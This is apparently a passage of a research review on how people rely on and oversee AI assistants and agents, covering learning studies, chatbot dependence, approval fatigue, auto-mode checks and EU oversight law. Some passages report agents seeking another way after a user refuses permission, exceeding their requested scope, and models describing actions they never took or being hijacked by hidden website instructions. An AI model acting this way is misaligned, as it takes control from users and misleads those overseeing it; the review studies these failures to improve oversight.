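Checking an assistant's answer takes some knowledge of the subject, and people who have relied on assistants for years may have less of it. Pattie Maes accepted this drawback of delegation in her debate with Shneiderman. People can come to depend on an assistant in several ways, and each takes different evidence to establish.

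People who ask an assistant may learn less about a new subject because the assistant does the work. To show this, researchers have to assign people at random to learn with or without the assistant and then test everyone without it. People may also perform worse when they lose access to the assistant, even at something they could do before. Showing this also requires a test at the start, because a low score at the end could mean that people lost a skill or never had it. Another test weeks later would show whether the loss lasts. People may also become emotionally attached to an assistant or use it compulsively. An experiment on this has to run for weeks and include people who don't use the assistant at all. Ideally, it would also control how much time the other participants spend with it, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more.

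### Learning from a summary or from web pages

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, report seven experiments with 10,462 people. In one, 1,104 people researched how to plant a vegetable garden, some with Google and others with ChatGPT, and then wrote advice as if for a friend. Hedrih (2026), summarising the results in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, writes that people who learned from a language model's summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, felt less ownership of it, and wrote texts that were shorter and more alike.

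Google and ChatGPT may have supplied different facts, so another experiment gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. A third experiment compared Google's ordinary results on healthier living with its AI summaries. Summaries still led to shallower knowledge. Adding links to the sources didn't help much. In an experiment with about 800 people, a version of ChatGPT provided links, but only about one in four people clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

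Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people come to understand a subject by finding and combining sources, and a summary spares them that work. In an experiment described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on language models less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

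These are indirect measures of knowledge. Someone can know a lot about vegetables and still write only two lines, especially when, as here, the pay doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. People's own reports of how much they learned are also unreliable, as the experiment by Alavi and colleagues showed. And since the people with summaries spent less time learning, they may have learned about as much per minute. The experiments are good evidence that people who read a summary stop sooner and have less to say afterwards, but weaker evidence that people learn less from half an hour with summaries than from half an hour with web pages.

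A summary doesn't always end the search, either. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary browsing and found that people visited a wider range of websites after they started using language models, and increasingly combined the models with traditional search. These people had chosen to use the models, and they may not have learned from the sites they visited. But the result makes it less likely that the laboratory finding, in which one in four people clicked a link, is typical of people with a real question.

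Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tested this kind of combination. They tracked the eye movements of 96 students as they worked on a problem about an online shop's after-sales rules, using conflicting or incomplete information. One group of 32 could use only ChatGPT, another could use only the search engine Bing without AI answers, and the third could use both. The researchers told all the students to check the relevant claims.

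The students with only ChatGPT finished fastest, found the work least demanding and trusted their tool the most. They also looked least at information about sources, such as publishers and dates, and revised their answers less often. The students with both tools spent 27.9% of their viewing time on source information, and 25 of the 32 tried to check a claim against a second source. The group with both tools also did best on a similar problem immediately afterwards.

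However, they still had both tools for that second problem, so their scores reflect what they could do with help, not what they had learned. Marks also depended partly on source quality, which put students who couldn't open a web page at a disadvantage. More tellingly, students who spent more of their time on source information scored higher, even after adjustment for the tools they had. Checking may have improved their answers, but conscientious students probably check more and write better answers.

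### Practising with an assistant and working without it

Stronger evidence about learning comes from experiments in which people practise with an assistant and then take a test alone. In the largest, described in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023 as they reviewed mathematics they had already covered in class. The students came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

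Some students practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to protect learning by guiding students instead of solving problems for them. Both ran on GPT-4. Students with GPT Base did 48% better on the practice problems than students with only their notes and textbook, but 17% worse on a test without AI.

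GPT Base more likely took away useful practice than made students forget mathematics they already knew, since the students with books had worked through the problems themselves. The result is much the same for a student about to take an exam, but for an adult who already has a skill, it matters a great deal whether an assistant makes that skill decay or only slows further improvement.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Participants worked through a series of problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem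 without a penalty.

| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI, but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had the assistant. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points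 to 6, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.239). The paper's claim that people give up more easily after using AI therefore depends on the other two experiments.

As in the Turkish school, the people without AI had had more practice. Ten minutes is too short for the others to have forgotten how to subtract fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that fast answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder. This could explain why people skipped problems. But they may also have skipped them because they earned the same either way, or because they were annoyed at losing a helpful tool. They took the test immediately, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

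Short experiments can't settle whether experienced people lose skills after months or years of using AI. Liu and colleagues cite research by Budzyń and colleagues on doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI, but describe it as largely correlational.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short, realistic tasks with Trio, a Python code library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

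The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), even though all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second. The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by having to fix them alone. This result is awkward for anyone who expects programmers to supervise AI-written code, because finding errors is the skill they would need most. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic programme, so they had no obvious commercial reason to look for this result.

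In early trials on another recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it despite explicit warnings. This may mean that some programmers already find it hard to work without an assistant, or only that people who do online tasks for money like to finish quickly.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is an interview study of junior software developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something or which software library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. One developer said it sometimes felt as though "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". These are only impressions, but they suggest that an assistant can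 replace conversations with colleagues in addition to web searches.

### Answers, hints and explanations

The kind of help an assistant gives seems to matter more than whether people use one. The best evidence is from the Turkish school, where students were randomly assigned to different programs. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice than those with only books, and GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm that GPT Base caused on the later test. But students who had used GPT Tutor did not do clearly better on that test than those who had only books, so the practice scores alone would have overstated how much it helped them learn.

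In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people reported how they had used the assistant. The 189 who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 82 who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the people who had never had an assistant (77%). But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the difference may not be due to the hints. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant can't teach anyone more than not having one, so these people were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems.

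Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants' screens and sorted the programmers with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
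| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last group, much like the first, had the assistant write the code. They took under five minutes longer but scored more than twice as high. With two people in one group and four in the other, this difference could easily be chance, and more curious programmers may ask more questions anyway. Still, the pattern fits the school experiment. The people who scored lowest had the assistant fix their errors, and fixing errors seems to have taught the others most.

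### Studies in which students learned more with AI

Other research is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews four meta-analyses from 2025, each of which combined the results of many studies. In all four, language models were associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, and with better motivation. But most of the studies lasted only a few weeks and didn't test students again later. They also measured learning in different ways, and it was hard to tell how much of the gain came from the assistant rather than from the teaching around it.

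*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reviews only randomised trials. In 12 trials with 955 students, those who had a language model as a personal learning aid scored about half a standard deviation higher on knowledge tests. The results varied so much that a similar trial could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.8 standard deviations to a gain of 1.9. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

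*More polished, not necessarily more learned* (Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin, 2025) describes a Swedish university course in which 118 students could write a report alone, have a language model revise their draft, or have it write the report and then approve the text. The next day they took a supervised exam on the same subject, and the three groups did about equally well. Because students chose their own group, however, those who had the model write their report may already have known the material.

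These findings don't necessarily conflict with those from the Turkish school. A student stuck at home with nobody to ask may learn a lot from an assistant's explanation, while one who would otherwise have worked out the answer may learn less. An average over many courses can therefore be positive even if ready-made answers harm learning, particularly when teachers plan how their students will use the assistant. The average is also hard to interpret unless students took the final test without AI, because it otherwise partly measures how good the assistant is.

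### Is an assistant like a calculator?

People had similar worries about pocket calculators in the 1970s, when some teachers feared that children would be unable to count once the batteries died. Voinea and colleagues summarise the half-century of research that followed. On average, students who used calculators learned mathematics as well as other students or slightly better, with no general loss of skill. They also liked mathematics more, and they gained most when teachers designed lessons around the calculator. Differences between groups of students depended more on teaching quality than on who had a calculator.

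The calculator research also included students who practised with the tool and then took a test without it, the situation that harmed the Turkish students. The calculator users gained little in such tests, but they didn't do worse than others.

Voinea and colleagues' comparison of calculators and language models offers a reason. A student who splits a restaurant bill with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to add, know to divide the total by the number of friends, and work out what the result means, because the calculator does only the arithmetic. A language model can do all of this if the student pastes in the question, so the student may practise nothing. The student also has less reason to keep thinking after reading a finished explanation than after seeing a bare number. Unlike a calculator, which is right whenever the student enters the right calculation, a language model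 can answer a clear question wrongly.

Only this last difference matters less as models become more accurate. A perfectly reliable assistant would still leave the student without practice. Whether that is a loss depends on the skill. Few adults need long division, but children need to learn fractions before they can learn algebra, as Liu and colleagues point out. And a programmer who can't find errors has to trust the assistant's code.

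### Four weeks of talking to a chatbot

People may also need an assistant for company. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Maes is a co-author, as are four employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned a type of conversation: personal topics such as what the user was grateful for, impersonal ones such as the history of technology, or anything the user liked.

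At the start and end, participants answered questionnaires about loneliness and how much they socialised with other people. The researchers also measured emotional dependence, such as distress at being without the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

By the end of the experiment, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the changes may have had other causes, such as holidays or the season.

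The comparison between text and voice is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. At equal amounts of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. The estimated differences were small, at most 0.11 points on four- or five-point scales. A simple theory of social presence predicts the opposite, because a voice should make a chatbot seem more like a person and encourage attachment. Fang and colleagues found that people revealed more about themselves in text, and that the chatbot's written replies showed empathy more often. They also suggest that people who type can imagine the chatbot with whatever personality suits them.

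But this comparison holds daily use equal, and people spent about 40% more time with the engaging voice than with the text chatbot (an average of 6.16 minutes a day versus 4.35). If time with a chatbot makes people dependent, a voice that keeps them talking could do harm that this comparison doesn't show. The advantage of the voices also faded among people who used the chatbot heavily each day. In that group, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who typed.

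Time spent with the chatbot had the most consistent association with bad outcomes. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less with others, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. Long conversations may have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more. An experiment that assigned some people five minutes a day and others thirty could separate these explanations.

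People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who talked about whatever they liked. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. An assistant that helps with practical questions all day may be harder to give up than one that asks about feelings, although the finding about heavy users also depends on how long people chose to talk.

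People who trusted the chatbot more at the end also reported more dependence. The researchers measured trust only once, so they can't tell whether trust or dependence came first. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on flattery by randomly assigning who got the flattering model, but wanting to use a model again falls far short of compulsive use.

Few of Fang's participants came close to compulsive use. After a week, their average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, one designed as a friend or partner. Those who had were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of the trial. The trial is therefore reassuring about using a chatbot for a few minutes a day, but it is much weaker evidence about people who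 use one for hours because they have nobody else to talk to.

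## How can a person oversee an assistant that carries out tasks?

People who rely on an assistant for answers can decide not to act on them. An agent acts by itself, so a mistake may cost money before the user learns of it. The user also has to judge a plan, a series of actions and a result, rather than a single answer.

### A trip for under £600

Suppose someone in London asks an agent to book a return flight to Amsterdam and two nights in a hotel for no more than £600 in total. The agent plans to find a flight, pay for it, find a hotel, pay for that and send the confirmations. It pays £340 for a non-refundable flight and then finds that the cheapest suitable hotel costs £290. It books the hotel anyway, so the trip costs £630.

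| Stage | What the user could check | What the user could do | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The order of the steps and what the budget includes | Edit or reject the plan | Nothing yet |
| Search | The dates, websites and filters | Pause the agent and correct it | Nothing, apart from lost time |
| Payment | The price, the conditions and the total so far | Approve or refuse | A non-refundable fare |
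| Result | The bookings and receipts | Cancel or rebook | Anything past its cancellation date |

The best time to catch this mistake is at the start, when the plan shows that the agent will pay for the flight before finding out the price of a hotel. Later, requests to approve a £340 flight and a £290 hotel each look fine unless the screen also shows the total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent's action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it.

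### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers faced similar problems decades ago in chemical plants and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who now only monitors a process may lose the skill needed to control it. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. They also need to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called to an emergency has to act on much less information.

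Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check whether each decision is right when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

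A software agent that books travel is easier to supervise than an aircraft in one way: it can wait an hour before paying for a hotel, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the pilot thinks. The other problems remain. Someone who hasn't booked a trip for years may not think to ask whether the fare includes a suitcase, and few people want to watch an agent scroll through hotels.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of later experiments, connected two kinds of failure. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, which happens when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the system didn't point them out (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). Experts were susceptible to both, and neither practice nor instructions reliably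 protected them.

This is a problem for agents, because people use them largely to free their attention for something else. One user of a Microsoft agent said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" would defeat the purpose.

### Approving the plan

Many agents show a plan before they start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much this helps. In the study, 248 people used an agent that ran on GPT-3.5 to carry out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights between London and Amsterdam or arranging a week in Japan with a list of sights and hotels that cost no more than 10,000 yen a night.

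The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest only looked at what the agent did. The table shows how often the agent completed the task correctly.

| What participants could do | Flights | Trip to Japan | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98% | 6% | 54% |
| Approve or correct each action | 91% | 23% | 53% |
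| Edit the plan | 92% | 3% | 47% |
| Both | 90% | 22% | 56% |

The agent's plan for the Japan trip was correct from the start, but the agent later tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so editing the plan couldn't help. Approving each action did help, but more than three quarters of the people who could do so still ended up with the wrong trip. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups weren't significant.

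On average, editing made the three plans that were already correct slightly worse. The unfamiliar format, which allowed only one action per main step, may partly explain this, but some edits did real harm. In a task about setting alarms, the agent succeeded about 92% of the time with its own plan and just under 80% of the time when people could edit it. Editing clearly helped only one plan, in which the agent had put two currency exchanges into a single step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got both exchanges done, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it.

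Plan approval is therefore most useful when the plan is bad, but participants rarely recognised a bad plan. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% said they distrusted each of the three flawed ones. One participant who could edit wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Even when the plan was flawless, 235 of 717 cases ended in a wrong result.

Being involved made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence, but it didn't make them better at judging the outcome. In the group that only watched, 94% got the wrong trip to Japan, and just 37% correctly judged whether the agent had succeeded. Newer agents make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but their plans are at least as well written, so a flawed plan may be even harder to spot.

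Plans are better suited to collecting preferences than to catching errors. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that drafts a plan in plain sentences and waits for the user to change or accept it. In a study, the 12 participants often edited plans to add personal preferences, and several found this easy. The person going to Amsterdam could add that the hotel must be near the station, which no agent could know without being told.

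The researchers also estimated how much a little human knowledge could improve results. Working alone on 162 research questions, the agent completed 30.3%. With help from a simulated user who had a human-written method for each question, it completed 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. But the simulated user was another language model, which doesn't get bored. It gave the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks and sometimes gave away the solution. The test shows that timely, relevant information helps the agent, but not that a busy person would provide it.

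### How approval becomes a habit

A permission prompt requires the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In Magentic-UI, developers label each kind of action by whether it can be undone. The agent may scroll a page without approval but needs approval to upload a file. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed. This resembles Horvitz's rule that a system should be more certain before it does something that is hard to reverse.

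Getting the number of approval prompts right is difficult. Six of the 12 participants thought the agent didn't need to ask before putting an item in a shopping cart, while others preferred too many prompts to too few. Participants generally wanted to approve payments. Four also asked for an option besides yes and no, since someone who refuses a hotel usually wants a different one.

The best data on how people respond to approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these prompts cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

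That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless and useful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands, but people can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

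This decline isn't surprising. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A careful user would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command. Each click on "approve" lets the work continue, and 999 times out of a thousand nothing bad happens. The dangerous prompt appears in the same box, with the same button, as the harmless ones.

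Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. An agent that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust and asks less often could therefore be responding to its user's tiredness.

Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever is inside that file. An assistant booking a flight could cause the same problem by asking for permission to click "Continue" on a page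 where the airline has already ticked a box for insurance. Because the paper analysed only reports of failures, it can't show how often review works.

### Replacing the prompts with an automatic check

Anthropic responded by letting software handle most approvals. In "auto mode", a program checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside the user's working environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The human testers had caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users.

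The company was testing its own product, and the experiment probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A high rate of blocked commands is also easy to achieve by blocking too much. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were necessary.

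Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

The results are still strong evidence against relying on a person to approve hundreds of similar commands. A person is still needed, since the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working properly. With auto mode, users see fewer actions and are less likely to notice a failure.

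### Do experienced users step in when they need to?

Experienced users may approve fewer of an agent's actions and still keep control by watching it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from Claude Code that seem to fit this. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

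Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to active monitoring. The change in behaviour is real, but Anthropic mentions two other possible reasons for it. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval, so some of the change may be people finding the setting they wanted. The experienced group also leaves out many of those who gave up, because people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times.

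Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% occurred when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% when the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step personally.

The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of oversight unless we know how many were needed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so the drop was probably a good sign. To find out whether experienced users step in at the right time, researchers would have to plant errors in an agent's work and compare how many experienced and less experienced users stop. The experiment with dangerous commands tested approvals this way, but not interruptions.

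People who plan to step in "when needed" may also fail to notice that their attention has drifted. In a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe lapses in their oversight afterwards but might not recognise them as they happened.

An assistant's work is easier to oversee in programming than in most other tasks, because programmers can run tests, compare versions and review code before anyone uses it. If an assistant books a hotel in the wrong part of Amsterdam, no error message appears, and the traveller may discover the problem only on arrival.

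Agents can reduce this burden by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The travel agent could report that the hotel would put the trip £30 over budget and ask whether to go ahead. This helps only if the agent notices the problem, and its questions, like permission prompts, can be badly timed or unnecessary.

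### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Magentic-UI shows the browser as the agent uses it, and the user can pause the agent, take over the mouse and hand control back. Participants used this to correct mistakes, for example when the agent looked up prices for a Monday after they had asked for a weekend.

An unusually long run can be a sign that the agent is failing. On a standard set of web tasks, the agent took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, probably because it kept trying other approaches. If a display flagged tasks that were running long, users could check on those without watching throughout.

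Watching an agent can also protect people from tricks on websites. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people observed an agent on manipulative pages and could approve or veto its actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises research by Tang and colleagues, which found that this kind of oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but took mental effort and narrowed their attention. For example, a user who concentrates on a ticked insurance box may miss that the flight leaves from the wrong airport.

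A stop button doesn't reverse what the assistant has already done. Four of Magentic-UI's 12 participants wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there, particularly when they hadn't been watching when the mistake happened. Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment also wanted an undo button, but for their own edits to the plan.

Going back works well for a search or a draft. For the trip, the agent could repeat the hotel search with a lower limit, but that wouldn't refund the flight. A better design would delay irreversible actions until the end. The agent would find the flight and the hotel, show the total of £630 and ask once before paying for either. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action.

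An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions could ask rarely. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 125 (0.8%) of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude classified the actions for this estimate, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. Some actions also become irreversible later, such as a hotel booking that can be cancelled for free only until Friday.

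Refusing permission doesn't always stop an agent, either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are built to look for another way when a user turns down a request. The practitioners had also seen agents do more than they were asked to do without breaking any permission rule. An agent allowed to use the traveller's calendar to check dates might also move a meeting to make room for a cheaper flight.

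### What the agent's own account is worth

After a task, users usually have a log of the agent's actions and a summary written by the agent, but they may not read even a complete log. Participants in the Magentic-UI study ranged from one who went through all the code and screenshots to one who glanced at the results as they appeared. Several checked only when the outcome looked wrong, which would not catch a mistake that looked plausible. Some found the agent's written reasoning too long and preferred screenshots.

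Even participants who noticed a problem didn't always act on it. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another asked for all the tuna recipes on a site, got five of the six and considered that good enough. Both choices may have been reasonable in a study where nothing depended on the result, but they show that making an error visible doesn't ensure that someone will correct it.

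A log may also leave out important assumptions. For example, a user who reads "selected the cheapest hotel" can't tell from that line that the agent left out the city tax. In three user studies of such records, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) identified built-in assumptions as one difficulty in checking an agent's work. Another was that users' ideas of a correct result are subjective and change as the task proceeds.

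Another weakness of the agent's summary is that it comes from the same model that did the work. If the model misread the £600 as a limit for the flight alone, it will report that it kept to the budget. Models have also described actions they never took, as the technical report on OpenAI's o3 found. And if a malicious website has hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, the summary may be part of the deception. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research by Li and colleagues in which people rarely noticed that someone was using a compromised agent to deceive them.

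Some agents also show the reasoning the model writes while it works. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A summary can still help users catch up. One participant in the Magentic-UI study was comfortable returning to a task because the agent always summarised its work, although two others found returning difficult. But the evidence that the agent booked the right trip is in the airline and hotel confirmations and the card statement, which the model didn't write. An interface can put these next to the summary so that users can check the total in a few seconds.

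### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An assistant that books travel wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that shortlists job applicants generally would.

Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

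- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

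Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. That seems wise, given how people treat frequent prompts. Anthropic also advises lawmakers against such a rule, though it has an interest in the matter because it sells agents. The duty about automation bias looks weaker. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent this bias, so an on-screen warning would probably change little. The power to reverse a decision may help an applicant the system wrongly rejected, but only if the recruiter looks closely enough to notice the error.

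## Which interface designs help people rely on assistants only when they should?

Warning people about automation bias does little by itself, so researchers have tried changing the interface. Some designs mark doubtful answers or show sources. Others hold back the answer until the user has thought about the question.

A good design makes people follow fewer wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. Reducing overreliance is not enough by itself, since an assistant that never answered would also do that. The mistakes a design prevents must also justify the time it takes and any loss of users' goodwill.

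The balance depends on how often the assistant is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, then

share of correct final decisions = p × R + (1 − p) × W

A design can make people more accurate when the assistant is wrong but slightly less accurate when it is right. Many experiments use an assistant that is wrong half the time, so the two cases count equally toward overall accuracy. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, people's accuracy when it is right counts 19 times as much as their accuracy when it is wrong. The same design can therefore raise overall accuracy in an experiment and lower it in ordinary use.

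### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In the car experiment, nothing on the screen suggested that the cargo figures might be wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 120 people used a similar tool. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next. One group saw measurements in red if their probability was 50% or less, another also saw the more probable measurements in green, and another saw no colours.

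| | Right choice when the model erred | Reliability rating (out of 5) | Search experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Both coloured versions significantly improved people's choices on the difficult comparison. The three groups did about equally well on the two easy comparisons, so there was little sign of underreliance. People took somewhat longer with the coloured versions and rated them slightly lower, though the difference in ratings could be due to chance.

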